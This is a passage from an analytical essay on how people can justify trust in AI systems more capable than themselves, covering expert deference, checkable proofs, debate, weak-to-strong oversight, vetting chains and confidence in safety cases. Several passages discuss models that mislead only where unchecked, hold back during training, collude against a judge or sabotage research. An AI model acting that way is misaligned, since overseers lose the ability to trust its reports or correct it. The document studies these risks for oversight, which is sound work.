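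Hardwig adds that a chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence. When the engineers rely on the model, and the model relied on a second model's summary, the engineers' trust is justified only if the second model inspected the software.

A layperson may also refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the answer, lying or covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments themselves. A system more capable than all its evaluators has no human peers who could test its arguments.

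Hardwig describes lay trust as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that it needn't be, and lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree. All five are still available when the expert is an AI system, but most are weaker.

Laypeople listening to two experts argue usually can't assess the technical premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of it because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing much. Fluency is even less informative in language models, which produce fluent replies on any subject, whether or not the replies are true. The parts of an argument that a layperson can check are still useful evidence. For example, an engineer can check a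 model's claim that line 212 of a program ignores a sensor by reading that line.

Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show that agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound programs and 10% of faulty ones. An approval then multiplies the odds of soundness by 9, and approval by a second, independent reviewer with the same record would raise the factor to 81. But if the second reviewer is a slightly altered copy of the first, and endorses 95% of the first one's correct approvals and 90% of its mistaken ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by only another 1.06. A company can run a thousand copies of a model and have them vote, which averages out random errors but leaves the mistakes that all the copies share. Models from different companies are more independent, though they learn from much of the same text.

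Experts grant credentials by certifying that someone has mastered what they themselves know, so they can certify an AI system only up to roughly their own level. Passing an exam may also be weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's, because a person who passes a medical exam can usually do many things it leaves out, whereas a model may pass and still fail at something any doctor finds easy.

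Evidence about interests and biases bears most directly on motive. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits but only 5% of those funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions. If the right share was 38% for both groups, and every unfavourable conclusion in the company-funded studies was deserved, then about a third of the other company-funded studies should also have been unfavourable. The companies may have funded studies of better drugs, in which case this estimate is too high. An AI developer's financial interest in a favourable safety verdict is just as visible. But a model has no finances or career from which an outsider could infer aims of its own, and training that rewards approval can tilt its answers towards what its evaluators like to hear. Interpretability may eventually provide better evidence about motive.

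Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence about expertise. In 2000 few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one occurs. A layperson who sees an astronomer's predictions repeatedly come true can infer expertise without knowing any astronomy. Such records are easy to collect for AI systems, which can answer thousands of questions in an hour, but the records are mainly evidence of competence.

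Some philosophers object that applying Goldman's tests well takes expertise, for instance to tell whether two experts are independent. This makes the tests less useful to a hospital than to a developer, who can look up which models share training data.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that trust in AI agents should rest on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Falsifiability seems the most useful of these when the evaluators are less capable than the system. For example, if a model reports that no part of a program can change an alarm threshold after start-up, an engineer can refute the claim by finding one part that can.

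### How much weight a verdict deserves

Users of a system that deserves trust still have to decide what to do with their own opinions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from the idea that some systems are "artificial epistemic authorities", which are reliably better placed than their users to answer questions in some domain. On the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, users should replace their own reasons with such a system's verdict, because mixing in a less reliable judgement can only lower accuracy.

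Even when a model is more accurate than an engineer, the engineer's opinion helps show how far to trust the model's answer. Suppose a model judges correctly whether a program has a dangerous fault 95% of the time and an engineer 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and half the programs are faulty. They will disagree about 23% of the programs, and the model will be right about 83% of those, so an engineer who has to pick one answer should always pick the model's. But if both find a program sound, the probability that it is sound is 98.7%. If only the model does, the probability is 83%, which is far too low for software that controls a ventilator. An engineer who ignored their own opinion would estimate 95% in both cases.

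Lange raises three objections to preemptionism, and thinks that AI makes each of them worse than it is for human experts:

- Authorities can overlook something that a layperson knows. A system's good statistics can lead users to assume that it has already taken everything into account.
- Deference can trap people in a community with bad standards. AI systems also influence what their users read, and they rarely show the hesitation or incoherence that gives a bad human expert away.
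- A user who drops their own reasons may get none in return, because many systems give a verdict without an explanation that anyone could reconstruct.

Lange proposes instead that the user treat the system's verdict as one weighty reason among others. The user defers by default, but withholds deference or reconsiders if the question is outside the domain where the system was validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly didn't consider. Lange concludes that few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

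These conditions are sensible for a tool whose mistakes are unintentional. They help less with a system that misleads people only where they can't check, because such a system leaves no recurring errors for anyone to find. The first condition also rules out most of the verdicts a developer would want from a system more capable than the developer's staff, because nobody can validate the system directly on questions whose answers nobody knows.

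### A record on tasks that people can check

The usual way to extend trust to such questions runs like this:

- On tasks where people could check the answers, the system was almost always right.
- The tasks that people can't check resemble those tasks in every respect that affects whether its answers are right.
- So its answers to the tasks that people can't check are almost always right as well.

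A track record of any length bounds the error rate only on tasks that evaluators can check. Claims about the error rate on other tasks depend entirely on the second premise. Reweighting the test cases can't help, because by definition none of them are tasks that evaluators can't check.

Testers can support the premise for competence by measuring how accuracy falls as checkable tasks get harder and extrapolating to tasks that people can't check, which tend to be harder. Motive is more difficult to infer this way, because whether anyone can check an answer could itself affect the system's behaviour. A system that would mislead people only when they couldn't catch it would have a perfect record on everything they checked.

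The best remedy is to move tasks from the uncheckable group to the checkable one. Many answers that people call uncheckable are only expensive to check. The company could pick 300 of the model's finished reviews at random and pay a team to spend a month on each. If the team finds no mistakes, the error rate over all the reviews is at most 1% with 95% confidence. However, the team has to be able to recognise a mistake, and 300 months of work is a lot for a limit of 1%. Some questions, such as what a model would do with real power, can't be answered in advance however much the company spends.

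### Checking that is easier than producing

Sometimes a weak evaluator can check a result that only a much stronger system could have found. The standard example in computer science is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and is met if at least one of the three has its named value. A solution is a setting of all the variables that meets every condition. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible settings. Finding one that works may be extremely hard, but anyone can check a proposed setting by going through the list once.

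Mathematical proofs have the same feature when someone writes them in a language such as Lean, whose checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A recent example also concerns 3-SAT. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a method whose time grows more slowly. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, treats the hypothesis as refuted although Fortnow had not personally verified the proof. That was reasonable because the refutation came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis, and two people had already posted simpler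 proofs.

A checked proof is justified regardless of who wrote it, why they wrote it, or how many earlier attempts failed. Unlike the best test score among 1,000 versions of a system, a valid proof is no weaker as evidence because many bad ones came before it. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI behind OpenAI's release of more than 700 manuscripts earlier that month had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. That rate is evidence about the AI's competence, but it does not weaken the proofs that Lean accepted.

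People can have a proof checked without understanding it. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the refutation completely unreadable, and that outside experts prepared a clearer one before publication. Where there is no formal proof, mathematicians rely on the kind of deference Hardwig described. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he has given up on fully understanding some famous results and trusts their authors and other readers instead. Such trust works less well when hundreds of papers arrive overnight from a model with no reputation to lose.

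#### What the checker leaves open

Relying on a checked proof still means relying on the checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that the proof assistant Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) reports that Kumar produced it with the help of AI and that it exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that does the final checking. A separate checker did not have the same bug. But Lean (2026) acknowledges that a proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in the other checker, and Kumar had written one that did. Two checkers that almost never make the same accidental mistake can therefore still fail together if a capable system searches for a false proof that both wrongly accept.

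Someone also has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the version of the new method with the best bound does anything better than trying every setting only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The hypothesis concerned inputs that grow without limit, so the refutation stands, but it doesn't imply that practical software will run faster.

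Easy checking helps much more in confirming that a system is dangerous than in confirming that it is safe. 3-SAT illustrates this difficulty too. A setting that works is a short proof that a problem has a solution, but nobody knows a way to give an equally short proof, in every case, that a problem has none. Similarly, one harmful transcript establishes that a model can be made to cause harm, while the claim that nothing will make it cause harm is like the claim that a 3-SAT problem has no solution.

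### What a proof of safety would have to say

Mathematicians can prove that a precisely defined event never happens. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for small neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They proved, for example, that one network advises a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of inputs within stated ranges, which testing could not do. But "close" and "from the left" are defined as ranges of the numbers the network receives. The proof doesn't show that the sensors report the right numbers, or that a right turn is good advice.

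In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to advanced AI under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. People would then only have to check the proof, even if the system that produced it were far more capable than they are.

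For the ventilator, a proof might establish that the software never recommends removing the tube while the patient's measured blood oxygen is below a certain value. An engineer who fully trusts the proof could still doubt that the patient is safe. The theorem covers only the sensor's reading, which may be wrong if the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. Some patients with good readings also can't breathe unaided, so the specification doesn't capture the harm. The hospital can still have at most what Kaas and Habli call "fallible knowledge", because the premises that connect the theorem to patients are empirical.

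Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that this gap rules out proofs of safety against the harms people worry about most. Formal methods prove things about symbols, and nobody has a mathematical model of human bodies or societies detailed enough to derive that a chemical is harmless or that a message won't manipulate its reader. Defenders reply that they claim only safety relative to stated assumptions, and that people can measure progress by how far they shorten the list of assumptions. They add that a program without certain security holes is worth having even though an attacker can still trick an employee into revealing a password.

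Each side seems right about a different kind of harm. Proofs suit limits that a designer can state in terms of the computer itself, such as which files a program may change. For harms in the world, the approach still needs induction, but about the world model rather than the system's behaviour. That can be a gain, because researchers can test a world model against past data, and a model of how drugs affect breathing can serve many systems. The gain shrinks if the world model is so complicated that only an AI system could write it, because the evaluators would then need grounds for trusting that system.

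### Oversight by weaker judges

Most of what people want to know about an advanced system has no formal proof, so researchers have looked for informal counterparts to proof that let a weak judge reach the right answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner. They expected lies to be easier to refute than to defend.

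Suppose a model supports the claim "there are no dangerous faults" with a million-step argument, which is too long for any engineer to read. The model can divide the argument into ten parts and state a claim for each, and an opponent can pick the part it considers false. The model then divides that part into ten, and after six rounds a single step is left for the engineer to check. If the opponent always picks a part that contains an error, the engineer will catch any false argument while reading almost none of it. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect players, a judge limited to short checks could settle a much larger class of questions this way than by checking proposed solutions alone. That class includes claims that something has no solution, which are the kind needed for safety.

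In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested an approach called weak-to-strong generalisation. To imitate people training a system more capable than themselves, they trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model of about GPT-2's ability. With their best method, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better than its teacher but worse than it could have done with correct answers. The experiment measured competence and did not test a strong model with an incentive to exploit its teacher's mistakes.

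#### Experiments with debate

To test oversight, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. Akbir Khan and colleagues did this in 2024 by letting debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. Without a debate, language-model judges answered 48% of questions about the story correctly, and human judges answered 60%. After reading a debate, they answered 76% and 88% correctly. But the debaters could quote passages that software confirmed were in the story, so part of the improvement came from evidence that was easy to check. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in the same year that debate also helped in other tasks where the judge lacked a text. Results were mixed when the judge was instead less capable than the debaters, which is closer to the situation of people evaluating a system more capable than themselves.

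Debate also faces a theoretical obstacle, because the opponent has to be able to find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described long arguments whose conclusion is wrong although neither debater can find the faulty step. A dishonest debater could build such an argument deliberately. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version of debate that avoids the problem in theory, but only for arguments that don't depend on very small differences in the probability of each step.

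#### A safety case based on debate

Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It has four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during use, because training continues.
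4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

They present this as a research plan, and each claim could fail in an obvious way. The first fails if the agent holds back during training, so that training never discovers and rewards its best play. The second fails if errors that can't be found are common, or if two copies of one model learn to cooperate against the judge.

The fourth claim is needed because the second is only that the agent is mostly honest. Suppose the agent answers 10,000 research questions and is honest in 99.9% of them. The ten dishonest answers would do little harm if they were scattered at random through work that colleagues repeat and build on, but they could be disastrous if they all concerned whether the next model is safe to run. Debate training can at best make dishonesty rare on average, and a low average doesn't show which answers are dishonest. The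 argument is therefore weakest at the first critical try and works best for research in which no small set of answers decides anything irreversible.

### Chains of systems that vet one another

People who can't judge a very capable system may be able to judge one slightly more capable than themselves, and let it judge the next. If there are ten such steps, and each has a 99% chance of succeeding when all the earlier ones have, the whole chain has about a 90% chance of succeeding (0.99^10).

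| Chance that each step succeeds | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

These figures hold even if the steps aren't independent, because each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. But someone has to know the percentages. Showing with 95% confidence that a single step succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, and each trial needs a realistic successor whose faults the testers know.

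Errors also persist in a chain where each system evaluates its successor. If a system wrongly approves a dangerous successor, that successor makes the next decision and may approve others like itself. By contrast, when a good system makes a mistake about a patient, its next verdict is no less reliable. People can limit the effects of a wrong approval by keeping some checks outside the chain, such as random audits or a well-understood older model.

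Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2025 with four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 91%. When the overseen system was 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed, even with the best choice of steps, 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% at catching hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The games are simplified, but the results give little reason to assume a 99% success rate per step.

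#### The worry about circularity

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest. A company that uses AI systems to evaluate one another can make nearly the same mistake. If it trusts model B because model A approved it, and trusts A because B later reviewed A's work and found nothing wrong, then each approval rests only on the other. This circularity can be hard to see when it passes through several models, or when A wrote the tests that B passed.

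Using AI to check AI is not always circular. When each model checks its successor, the chain has to end, in Hardwig's terms, with someone who has evidence. People can have evidence about the first model because they can still check its work. Trust in the later models then rests on a real but fallible inference. The inference is strongest where checking work is easier than producing it, because a model can then judge the work of a more capable successor. As evidence about motive, the chain has the same weakness as every record on checkable tasks, since the first model may have behaved well because people could check it.

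### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no system can be both so reliable that people could accept whatever it told them and so capable that it never needed their help. The system may answer a question or say "don't know".

- It is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. If it answers at random, every answer that it gives with any probability above zero must be correct.
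- A group of people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate. Their assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on nothing, and it may be wrong.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to some problem, the system can solve that problem too with a probability above zero.

The theorem states that a system can have at most two of these properties. The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. In the simplest case, a system A has to say whether a program will eventually stop. A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Someone then writes a program G that runs A to find out whether G itself will stop. G runs forever if A answers that it will stop, and otherwise stops at once.

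1. If A says that G will stop, G runs for ever and A is wrong. So an accurate A never says this.
2. G therefore gets some other answer from A, and stops.
3. If that answer was "G will not stop", A is wrong again. So an accurate A must abstain.
4. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can go through these steps and conclude that G stops.
5. So people who trust A can solve a problem that A can't, and A does not have human-level reasoning.

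In this version, people don't need to trust A, because they could run G and watch it stop. Trust matters in the general proof, where the program has to stop on every possible input and nobody could try them all. Without trust, a person can show only that the program always stops *if* A is accurate, which A can also show. People get further than A by assuming without proof that A is accurate, and if that assumption is false, their conclusion may be false too. So the theorem gives no reason to think that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does.

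A similar limit applies to safety. An accurate and trusted system that always finishes and never enters a given set of harmful states can't recognise every program that people can prove will never enter them. Giving up perfect accuracy doesn't remove the limit entirely. If a system always finishes and its stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones, it will always abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99. Training a new version to handle such a program doesn't help either, because someone can write another one about the new version.

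Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases. The system could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and their counterexamples all work by calling the system on themselves. A safety claim that allows one failure in 10,000 doesn't require accuracy in their sense, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. If the ventilator software never calls the model that reviews it, the proof doesn't rule out a correct review.

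The theorem has more bearing on a chain of systems that vet one another, because a new AI system may well run the older system that vets it and change its behaviour according to the output. A developer should then expect "don't know" to be the correct verdict in some cases, and should not train the vetting system to avoid it. Those cases need an outside check, but a crude one is often enough. For example, a timer that halts the program after an hour guarantees that it stops, however it queries the vetting system and whatever output it receives.

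## Confidence in a safety argument as a whole

A safety case for a language model may rely on tests that found no failures, a comparison with earlier models, a proof about one small component, and another AI system's assessment. Any of these can be wrong. After judging each one separately, a developer still has to decide how confident to be in the conclusion that depends on all of them.

### The probability in a claim and confidence in the claim

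Many safety claims contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with the confidence people have in the claim. Suppose an assessor is 93% confident that at most 1 in 20 of the removals the ventilator system recommends are mistakes. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, warn that a non-expert may read 93% confidence as a 7% chance that the system will fail. The 7% is the chance that the claim is false, in which case the mistake rate could be 1 in 19 or 1 in 2.

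A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contrasts the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that harm above a stated size has at most a stated probability. The second claim is easier to support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give an example from industrial safety standards: an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets safety integrity level 3 might be 99% confident that it meets level 2. For equipment that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, level 3 means failing on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands and level 2 means failing on fewer than 1 in 100.

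Suppose the assessor assumes the worst about the remaining doubt, which is that the system fails every time.

| What the assessor relies on | Calculation | Highest chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 | 10.1% |
| 99% confidence in 1 in 100 | 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 | 2.0% |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 | 1.2% |

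The weaker claim gives the better guarantee. In the last row, the 1% of doubt that neither claim covers contributes 1 of the total 1.2 percentage points. Tightening the stronger claim to 1 in 10,000 would lower the total only to 1.1%.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. They had mainly aircraft controls and nuclear plants in mind. Their 2024 paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calls for deductive steps wherever smaller claims combine into a larger one.

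Suppose the hospital argues that its ventilator system is safe because it deals with three hazards: faulty sensors, unfamiliar kinds of patient and untrained staff. This argument isn't deductive, because there may be a fourth hazard. It becomes deductive if the hospital adds a "side-claim" that these are the only hazards, alone or in combination. The hospital then needs evidence for the side-claim, such as a record showing that it searched diligently for hazards using a recognised method.

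Bloomfield and Rushby are this strict because when the smaller claims only suggest the larger one, something is missing, and the gap may hide a dangerous fault. Rushby (2017) concedes in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that every safety case is ultimately inductive, because nobody is omniscient. Making every step deductive except those that introduce evidence confines the inductive doubt to those steps, so reviewers know where to look for it.

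In this method, engineers also weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers have checked a test oracle, the program that decides whether each test has passed, against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Good results on the old version are about as likely whether or not the oracle handles the new requirements correctly, so they don't support the claim that it does unless engineers learn more. A developer who grades a new model's answers with a program checked only on an older model's answers has the same problem.

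Engineers then look for defeaters. They have to refute each one, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or assess it and accept it as a residual doubt. People who build a safety case tend to look for support for it, so others should do some of the searching for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

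The search can stop when the case is *indefeasible*, meaning that the developers and reviewers have dealt with doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no new information would change the decision. Rushby explains the idea with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is justified and true, yet learning that the clock had stopped would take away her reason for holding it. Indefeasibility is therefore more demanding than the fallible knowledge that Kaas and Habli think a safety case can provide. It still allows residual doubts, provided that people have examined them and are sure they don't affect the decision.

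### Whether a learned system can meet the standard

Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its design deals with them. They leave AI and machine learning to other papers. Rushby (2017) argues more directly that the method assumes people can predict how the system and its surroundings will behave, and that learned systems break this assumption. In aviation, one adaptive program could adjust an aircraft's controls as it climbs from warm, dense air into cold, thin air, but regulators consider such programs too unpredictable, so manufacturers may use as many as 30 separately certified control programs instead.

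For less predictable systems, Rushby still requires that nobody has overlooked anything, but accepts weaker evidence for the individual claims. This works only if people can list what might go wrong. They largely can for the ventilator system, because it has two possible outputs and so can only wrongly recommend removal or wrongly fail to recommend it. Logic alone guarantees that this list of wrong outputs is complete. There is no such guarantee for a list of the harmful things a language model might write or do with its tools.

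Even for the ventilator, new information could overturn a prediction about next year. A different make of monitor might give readings on which the network performs badly. The hospital can instead claim that the mistake rate will stay below the limit as long as the monitors and the mix of patients stay the same, and then check continuously that they do. Rushby recommends such checks. A driverless car could use a map to work out that there should be a petrol station on the left, and check whether its vision system reports one. This can reveal that the vision system has stopped interpreting the scene properly, though it doesn't show that the system will notice a child.

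Herd and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such checks into changes in confidence. They tested the method in simulation on a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. Confidence in the claim about its performance rises gradually while the network keeps within a set limit for missed cones, and drops at once when it breaks the limit. Missed cones can be counted in the simulation because the simulator knows where every cone is, but a car on a real road usually has no record of a cone it missed.

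A simple monitor that can stop the system offers a stronger argument. Rushby describes a result he proved with Bev Littlewood. Suppose a network fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and engineers are 90% confident that its monitor is free of faults and will always stop the system in time. Even if a faulty monitor would miss every failure, the two together fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000 (0.001 × 0.1). Two failure rates can't generally be multiplied like this, because the same difficult situation may defeat both programs. Here, the second number is the chance that the monitor has any fault at all, which does not vary from one situation to the next. (The assessor's beliefs about the two numbers must not depend on each other either.)

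A case for the monitor may well be indefeasible if the monitor's rule is simple, such as never spending more than a set amount. A broad claim about a language model's behaviour seems unlikely to meet that standard, because one newly discovered prompt can change the verdict. Strictly, indefeasibility means that no further fact would change the verdict, but reviewers can establish only that they can't think of such a fact. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, could not have listed the January incident as a defeater, because the company had not yet discovered it.

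### Counting resolved doubts

In eliminative argumentation, engineers build a whole safety case by listing the ways in which a claim might be false or its evidence worthless, then trying to rule them out one at a time. John Goodenough and colleagues proposed expressing the resulting confidence as a "Baconian" count, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, who thought that induction should proceed by excluding alternatives. A count of 9|10 means that the engineers have resolved nine of ten listed doubts, not that the claim has a 90% probability of being true.

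The count doesn't require anyone to invent a probability, but it treats all doubts alike. It is 9|10 whether the hospital's one unresolved doubt is that a report gives the wrong date for a staff training session or that half the test patients were also in the training data. Engineers can also raise the count by listing trivial doubts they know they can resolve. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, point out that people can often reword an ordinary claim as a doubt, which makes a case look more thoroughly challenged than it is.

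The count also doesn't allow for doubts that nobody has listed. One engineer they interviewed described an organisation that had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched for doubts systematically, it found about 25 problems that it had missed, and around 12 of them were hard to fix. Several interviewees complained that the method has no rule for when to stop looking. Finding an eleventh doubt changes 9|10 to 9|11, so a team that keeps looking gets a worse score than one that stops.

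Two teams that search separately for doubts about a safety argument can roughly estimate how many they have both missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 doubts, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's doubts, so if it found half of all doubts, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about 5. This assumes that all doubts are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to miss the same obscure ones, so the number missed is probably higher.

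Safety engineers disagree about whether resolving a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves the question open. In Bayesian terms, the answer depends on whether the doubt had already lowered the earlier figure. If the hospital put its confidence in its case at 90% partly because it feared that test patients' records had leaked into the training data, ruling that out should raise the figure. If it had never considered leakage, 90% was too high, and ruling leakage out only justifies the figure it had already given.

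### Multiplying and adding doubts

Probabilities can give different doubts different weights. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies two methods from Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. In this safety case, the company can't test a model for entirely new kinds of attack because nobody knows what they would look like, so it plans to detect them after release and take the model offline within seven days. The paper's confidence figures are invented for illustration.

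| Part of the plan | Time allowed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects any new kind of attack | 1 day | 0.6 |
| Staff update the safety case | 5 days | 0.9 |
| The company takes the model offline | 1 day | 0.8 |

The *product method* multiplies the confidences. If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.43. The *sum-of-doubts method* adds up the doubts, which are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and subtracts the total from 1, giving 0.3. The chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so this figure is a lower limit however the claims are related. (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats it as requiring independence, but it does not.)

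The argument also needs four side-claims, about whether each piece of evidence is relevant and whether the three parts together cover the seven days. With these included, confidence falls to 0.2 by the product method. The sum-of-doubts method gives a negative number, which is treated as zero.

To reach 95% confidence overall, all seven components need much more support. If they all have the same confidence p, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum-of-doubts method divides the total doubt of 5% equally among the seven, or about 0.71% each, so p is 99.29%. Confidence of 99.3% seems hard to justify for the claim that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day.

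A full safety case has many more parts. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial one with around 500 elements. If every element carried its own independent doubt, the product method would give these results:

| Components | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.27% | 93% |
| 30 | 99.83% | 74% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 37% |
| 500 | 99.99% | 0.7% |

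Longer and more careful arguments therefore get lower scores, which seems perverse. This happens partly because a longer argument states assumptions that a short one takes for granted. The short argument is open to the same doubts about those assumptions, but its score leaves them out and is therefore too high.

The methods can also be too pessimistic, because a conclusion can be true even if one of the claims supporting it is false. For example, if monitoring takes two days to detect an attack and staff update the safety case in four, the company can still take the model offline by the seventh day. Multiplying the probabilities of the claims gives the probability that every step goes to plan, but the conclusion requires only that the whole process take no more than seven days.

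#### Dependence between the parts

The three parts of the plan probably depend on one another, since they may share staff, budget and management. If a badly run company would fail at everything and a well-run one at nothing, the doubts largely overlap, and overall confidence could be as high as 0.6, the confidence in the weakest part. If the company can strengthen monitoring only by taking people away from the other tasks, the doubts add up, and overall confidence could be as low as 0.3. The product, 0.43, lies within this range. For seven components with 99.3% confidence in each, the range is about 95% to 99.3%. However the claims depend on one another, the probability that all of them are true cannot exceed the probability of the least certain one.

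Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts methods for general use, because both give very low results for large cases and take little account of how the argument is structured. A claim may depend on several smaller claims that must all be true, or engineers may have checked the same property in several ways, for example by testing a program and by analysing its code. In the latter case, the second check should raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses a different formula for each kind of step.

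Suppose a developer has two arguments that a model is safe and thinks each has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1%. But suppose both arguments assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and each one's 10% includes a 5% chance that this assumption is false. Even if their other flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is then about 5.3%, so the second argument roughly halves the doubt instead of cutting it to a tenth. Independent arguments are hard to find for learned systems. For example, the four grounds in Anthropic's risk reports would all be much weaker if the models were good at covert misbehaviour.

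### Doubts about the numbers

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a test of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They slightly altered the examples that each method's inventors had used. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, all 12 methods could produce implausible results. For example, if engineers are 99% confident that they have dealt with each of nine hazards but have done nothing about a tenth, a method that averages could still give 89% confidence. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for deciding to use a critical system.

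Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples, partly because they check an argument's logic before calculating anything. An argument that ignores the tenth hazard would fail that check. This is a reasonable defence against implausible formulas, but it doesn't show that claims with a calculated confidence of 95% are true 95% of the time.

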